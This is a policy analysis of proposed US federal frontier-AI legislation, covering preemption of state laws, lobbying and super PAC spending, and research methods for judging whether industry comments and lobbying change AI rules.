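Suppose a state requires a frontier developer to have an outside audit every six months, while the federal bill requires one a year. The state also has a law protecting children from harmful chatbots. "Full preemption" here means a ban on state AI laws like the one proposed in 2025, but with the federal audit added.

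| | Full preemption | Section 9(b) | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's stricter audit rule | Blocked | Blocked | Survives |
| Audits the company needs each year | One | One | Two |
| State's chatbot law for children | Blocked | Survives | Survives |

If the federal law sets a floor, the company needs two audits rather than three, as long as one of them can satisfy both governments. If the state had required an audit only every two years, the stricter federal rule would prevail under all three approaches. So although Section 9(b) protects many other state laws, it gives stricter state audit rules no more protection than full preemption would.

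If a federal law sets a floor that states can exceed, it can be hard to tell which law is stricter. For example, a state could require two audits a year that check only paperwork, while the federal law requires one that tests the safeguards. Congress would need to name someone to decide, or leave it to the courts.

The bill sets no delay for Section 9(b), its provision on state laws, but would give developers a year to publish frameworks and hire their compliance auditors. The adequacy assessments would start up to a year after the government licensed the first organization able to do them. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and blocked existing state laws, California's framework requirement would lapse that day, and the federal replacement would not apply until 2028. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, asked for state laws to remain until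 their replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes this gap and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### The price of preemption

Under both bills, companies accept federal duties and in return no longer have to follow different state rules. Bullock describes Obernolte as a longtime advocate of preemption who accepted real duties to get it, and Trahan as a supporter of stronger oversight who accepted preemption in return.

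State laws can make companies more willing to accept a federal law that replaces them. Suppose, for illustration, that each state law costs a company 10 a year and the federal law would cost 20. With one state law, the company is better off without the federal law, because it pays 10 instead of 20. With three, it pays 30, so the federal law would save it 10. If the federal law set only a minimum standard and left three stricter state laws in force, the company could pay as much as 50, or less if the same work satisfied several laws.

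The existing state laws overlap heavily, so complying with the third probably costs much less than complying with the first. Companies may fear the next set of laws more. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, Trahan's state.

State laws give safety advocates something to trade in negotiations over a federal law, and advocates still have those laws if the negotiations fail. An advocate who already has a tolerable state law can refuse a weak federal one, whereas in 2023 the alternative was to rely on promises. State laws also supply tested wording. According to Bullock, some transparency provisions in the June draft came almost verbatim from SB 53.

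State laws can also delay a federal deal, because each side may think that waiting will improve its position. Companies may wait because a court might strike down a state law, and advocates because another state might pass one. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the state laws differ and their number is growing.

The federal duties are becoming easier to agree on, and the remaining dispute is mostly over what states must give up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Less than two weeks later, six companies promised outside audits in the 2026 accord.

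On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would replace Section 9(b) with floor preemption and add rules for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Doing so would give advocates the federal duties without the concession that had persuaded Obernolte to support them. Companies would get a common minimum standard but not the single rulebook that CCIA wants.

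### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the law. Built In reports that several prominent companies formed super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million in pledges. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) put the industry's contributions to political committees that year at "hundreds of millions of dollars".

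Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. CNBC reported that the group planned to spend many millions of dollars on ads against him. Attacking someone who wrote a safety law also warns legislators elsewhere, so the spending could slow state laws even if Bores won.

Groups that wanted stronger rules spent money too. The week the June draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation launched ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". The group was trying to change a sitting member's position, whereas Leading the Future wanted to keep a candidate out of Congress.

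In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, and gained six governorships. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. So industry money did not produce a Congress clearly friendlier to preemption. But the national result can't show what either side's ads achieved, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters who worry about data centers may care more about electricity bills than safety audits.

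Fiefia's race is a smaller but more direct test of whether a Republican can win an election after the White House attacks his AI bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Local issues may have decided the race, but opposing the administration on AI didn't stop him from winning.

### What else could explain the dates

Trade groups asked for one national rule throughout this period, so their requests alone can't explain when Congress acted. Other events fit some of the dates better.

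Incidents explain part of the change between 2025 and 2026. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had motivated her to support the June draft. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Two days later, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors cited the breach in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026). By then the bill had been under revision for seven weeks, so the breach may have helped the bill win support but can't have inspired most of it.

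IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought it was probably no coincidence that the federal draft appeared in June, so soon after Illinois passed SB 315. At 269 pages, the draft was too long to have been written in the few days after the Illinois vote. The vote could still have affected when the sponsors released it, while the older laws in California and New York influenced what they wrote.

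Public opinion was a steadier pressure. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. Gizmodo reported a poll in which 63% of Trahan's constituents opposed weakening state laws on catastrophic risk, but the advocacy group behind the poll opposed the bill, so its figures deserve some caution. Polls like these may have made it easier for Trahan to ask for more, but they don't explain why she did so in November.

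Trahan released the floor proposal 16 days after the election changed the House majority, when Democrats no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. State legislators and safety groups had been asking for something similar since June, so the election probably gave their existing objection more weight.

Congress's own procedures also caused delay, independently of lobbying. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into 11 bills. By mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte, who hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined vote in December, called the process "frustratingly slow".

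Industry's demand for preemption probably did little to speed up a federal law in 2025, when its allies offered almost nothing in return. It may even have delayed one, because Congress spent months arguing about a moratorium on state laws instead of writing rules. In 2026 the same demand helped produce the most serious federal safety bill so far, since it gave a Republican who had supported the moratorium a reason to write binding duties. This is good evidence that companies can hasten the writing of a bill, though getting a law passed is harder.

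Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again. The new Democratic majority will be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. At the December panel, Schruers expected some progress toward a federal law but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Butler didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that a comprehensive one would. A year after the panel, New York's law will have been in force for most of a year and Illinois's first audits will be weeks away, so the companies will have more state rules to bargain over.

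## What studies of lobbying and public comments can show about influence

Trade groups objected to independent audits in SB 53, and California's legislators removed them. OpenAI asked European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and Parliament didn't. It is tempting to conclude that the companies caused both changes, but there are other possible explanations when a company gets what it asked for:

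- Officials may already agree. Trump disliked regulation before anyone phoned him, so he might have canceled the May 2026 signing anyway.
- Companies may ask for what they expect to get. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, suggests that groups' decisions to run such campaigns may depend on how likely they think they are to win. A lobbyist who backs only likely winners will look powerful.
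- Private contact leaves few records, so a public letter may get the credit for a phone call, or the reverse.
- Events can move both sides. The Hugging Face breach gave legislators a reason to demand more and companies a reason to accept it.

Researchers can also easily miss influence that did occur. A company can ask for twice what it wants, get half and appear to have compromised. It may also influence a law without changing anyone's mind. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a gift of information, political intelligence and labor to carefully chosen legislators. Suppose a legislator already opposes audits but has no time to write an amendment, so a lobbyist drafts one. A researcher looking for legislators who had switched sides would find none, even though the lobbyist had changed the bill.

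### What regulatory capture means

The modern theory of regulatory capture began with the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson). In the classic version, established firms want strict rules, such as licensing, because these keep competitors out. David Sacks accused Anthropic of roughly this in 2025. Later scholars also counted overly weak rules, unenforced rules and underfunded agencies as forms of capture.

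Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad laws that did not result from industry influence and good laws that companies persuaded legislators to pass.

Capture is harder to prove than influence. Even if companies caused California to drop its audits, a critic would have to show that the audits would have protected people. If competent auditors didn't exist, removing the requirement may have been sensible. People also disagree about what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

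Companies often know things that officials need to know. When CCIA warned the Commerce Department against collecting reports on model security by email, its advice was good, whatever its motives. One way to tell persuasion from capture is to ask whether an official would have accepted the same argument from someone with nothing to gain. Companies often give useful and self-serving advice together. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which former officials, now working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed real expertise with points that suited their employer.

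### What the interviews found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed people a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews |
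|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies and trade groups lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people they see as experts or admire | 7 |
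| Media capture | Companies influence journalists | 7 |

A think tank executive said that announcements such as the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. Critics worry that companies will define the problem in this way, though Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that rivals have to catch up. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for supporting SB 53.

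Few of the interviewees worried about Stigler's version of capture. Most feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One economist said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, but in early 2024 the US had hardly any binding AI policy for industry to capture.

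The counts show which channels experts notice, but not which ones work. An expert who sees "agenda-setting" on a list may well agree that it matters. Wei and colleagues also did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. This made it easier for interviewees to speak freely about the companies, but it left out the people who know what the companies asked for in private. No interviewee could say how a particular law would have read without lobbying.

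Press reports are also limited evidence of influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers at four universities identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about AI. Their method can find only what journalists noticed, and a reported attempt to influence a law may have failed.

### What companies put in their comments

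Public comments are a better record, because US agencies usually publish them and anyone can compare them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence that commenters cited to federal agencies:

1. They found 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI, from 10 agencies. Each had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.
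2. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals, and then duplicates and unreadable files. That left 2,664.
3. A language model extracted the citations. In a test against comments that people had marked by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of them, depending on the type.
4. The researchers sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government sources and websites. More than half were websites.
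5. They compared types of commenter, adjusting for the length of each comment and for differences between organizations and between the agencies' requests.

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. In the table, a score of 2 means twice as many citations as a business comment of equal length:

| Commenter | All citations | Research | Government sources | Legal sources |
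|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

*Not a statistically significant difference from businesses.

Tran and colleagues see a possible division of labor in which companies rely on informal sources and their trade groups use the legal and official sources that agencies work with. This fits other disputes, in which the trade group made the detailed objections.

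Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research, and that share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 commenters produced 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade groups or coalitions.

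In Tran and colleagues' data, universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures don't support their claim, made at one point, that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses' citations to their own research were notably more likely to be to preprints, at 64.1% compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers present the difference as a subject for further study.

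The study partly tested "information capture", in which companies gain control by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone work this way. But they counted citations, and a company's most valuable information may have no citation. For example, if a developer tells an agency how many hours a safety report takes to write, the agency can hardly check the figure. The experts in the 2024 interviews also worried about companies withholding information, which can't be detected by counting citations.

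Tran and colleagues take their title from a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to officials, and "issue advocates", who narrow them. They classify civil society groups as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. The evidence for this is thin, since an advocacy group can cite thirty sources of four kinds that all support the same demand. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment favored or how it used its sources.

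The study also couldn't test whether any of the comments worked, because many of the requests for comment had not led to a regulation. The Commerce Department's proposed 2024 reporting rule has the same problem. The trade groups' letters are public, but there is no final rule to compare them with.

### Whether comments change rules

Evidence of influence has to come from older rules on other subjects. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business comments influenced the final rules. The larger the share of comments that came from business, the more influence business had.

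Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found something similar at a later stage, when the White House's budget office reviews a rule. Across more than 1,500 rules, lobbying was associated with changes during the review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Businesses may have more influence on rules because they send more useful comments. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 proceedings on toxic substances at the Environmental Protection Agency. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, which the agency had to answer for its rules to survive in court. The firms also dominated informal meetings with officials. A firm that can afford engineers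 and lawyers can therefore have more influence even if officials treat every comment fairly.

Other findings are less favorable to business. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. But Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 854 rules by Alexander Love, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

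The size of the change matters as well, because a company could win most of its requests without getting any of the changes it cared about. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often.

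The 2025 US AI Action Plan is closer to this report's subject, although it only recommends actions and binds no company. The White House received 10,068 submissions, and the think tank IFP used AI to turn them into a searchable database of recommendations. IAPP's *AI in every home* compared the plan with comments from about 755 organizations.

Some requests matched government action. Just Security reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CNAS and the Business Roundtable all asked for energy and infrastructure reforms. The White House issued an order to speed up permits for data centers. But because five organizations asked for much the same thing, we can't tell from the match which of them mattered. An administration that wanted to beat China in AI would probably have wanted more data centers anyway.

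### Ranking the evidence

The available kinds of evidence differ a lot in strength. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly:

1. **Statements of support.** A company that praises a law may have shaped it, or may only want to look cooperative.
2. **Matching text.** If a law contains a company's wording, somebody may have copied it. An odd phrase is better evidence than a common one. Legislators also copy each other, as when parts of the June 2026 federal draft came almost verbatim from SB 53.
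3. **Before-and-after drafts.** These show what changed and when, so they can rule out a request that came too late. They don't show why anyone made the change.
4. **Testimony from people in the room.** Witnesses can give the reason, but they may exaggerate their own part or deny it. Their evidence is better when people with opposing interests agree, or when someone wrote it down at the time, as California's committee staff did for SB 53.
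5. **Comparison with similar bills that drew no opposition.** Only this gives an estimate of what would have happened anyway. It requires enough similar bills, and there are still few on frontier models.

The order is not strict. Two reliable witnesses are worth more than a comparison between two bills that differ in a dozen ways.

Suppose a state bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, a trade group asks for 15 days, and the final law allows 15 days. If the group then praises the legislature for listening, that is almost worthless as evidence of influence, because the group would say so in any case. The matching number is slightly better evidence, but California already uses 15 days, so the sponsor could have copied that. A match on an unusual number, such as 11 days, would be much stronger evidence.

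The drafts show that the deadline changed a week after the trade group's letter arrived. This fits the group's account, but a private call from a company or a complaint from the state's emergency agency could also explain the change. A member of the sponsor's staff then says that the agency had asked for more time because it couldn't handle reports at the weekend. The trade group probably made little difference if the agency's emails confirm this, but its claim looks stronger if the agency has no record of asking.

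Suppose there are 20 similar bills in other states. The trade group opposed 10, and legislators lengthened the deadline in six of them, so the group could truthfully advertise a 60% success rate. But legislators also lengthened the deadline in four of the 10 bills that the group ignored. If the two sets of bills are otherwise alike, about four of the six changes would have happened without the group, and the chance that its opposition made the difference in any one of the six is about one in three.

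Even that estimate of one in three depends on which bills the group chose to oppose. It is too high if the group picked bills whose sponsors already seemed willing to compromise, and too low if it picked those with the most determined sponsors.

### A better study

A better study would start before anyone knew the outcome. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, used a random sample of 98 policy issues, which avoids studying only the famous fights. Researchers could do the same with state AI bills:

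1. Choose bills at random soon after legislators introduce them, including dull ones.
2. Interview each sponsor's staff about which clauses they would give up, and keep the answers sealed until the final vote.
3. Record every request from companies, trade groups, advocates and government agencies, with its date.
4. Have people who don't know who asked for what judge how much each clause changed.
5. Compare clauses that companies opposed with clauses in the same bill that they left alone.

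Comparing clauses within a bill helps because the same legislators vote on every clause and the same news affects them all. Companies usually oppose the most expensive clauses, and legislators may have their own doubts about those clauses, but the sealed interviews would reveal some of these doubts.

An agency could also run an experiment by removing the names from a random half of the comments on a draft rule before its staff read them. If businesses' requests succeeded just as often without their names, their arguments would probably matter more than their status. The staff might still recognize a company that described its own products, so the test would work best for comments that make general arguments.

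Agenda-setting would be much harder to study. One policy executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone drafts a proposal may be the most important. If a conversation at that stage persuades a legislator not to propose licensing, researchers have no clause to compare. They would have to interview legislators about ideas they had dropped.

Most of this research would need records that governments and companies don't now routinely publish:

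- a log of officials' meetings with companies and trade groups, with any documents that changed hands;
- every dated draft, with a reason for each important change and the name of any organization that asked for it;
- the amendments that companies propose in private;
- which members of a trade group supported its position, and which objected;
- who paid for the research that commenters cite.

California's expert group on frontier AI published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and explained how it had used them, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Industry, universities and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the responses. Because the group had promised not to attribute feedback to individuals, outsiders can see how the report changed but not whose feedback led to the changes.

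That promise of confidentiality served a purpose, because an engineer might criticize an employer's safety practices only in confidence. Governments could withhold the names of individuals but publish those of organizations, or release the names a year after a law passes. A delay would make the records less useful to people fighting over the bill, but researchers could still use them.
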